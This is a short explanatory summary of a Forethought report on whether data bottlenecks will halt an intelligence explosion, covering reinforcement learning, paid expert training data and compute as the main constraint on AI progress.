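Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, published *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* in September 2026. It argues that data shortages were already reducing the gains from larger pre-training runs, and that a lack of good internet text made progress in 2025 slower than it would otherwise have been. But the overall pace held up because developers had found other ways to improve their models, especially reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from whether it succeeds.

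Developers have also started paying for examples of skilled work that a larger crawl of the web would not provide. Forethought cites a report that OpenAI hired former investment bankers to build financial models as training examples. Villalobos and colleagues had calculated that paying people to write general text would be uneconomical, but a small amount of expert work may be worth a high price.

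Forethought treats compute as the more serious constraint on AI research as a whole. Researchers can use the same data in every experiment, but each experiment needs more compute. Many of the substitutes for human text also need compute, including repeating text, training several models on it, generating new examples and practising on tasks. A developer who runs short of text therefore has more reason to buy chips, and spending on compute could stay far ahead of spending on data even while text is scarce.
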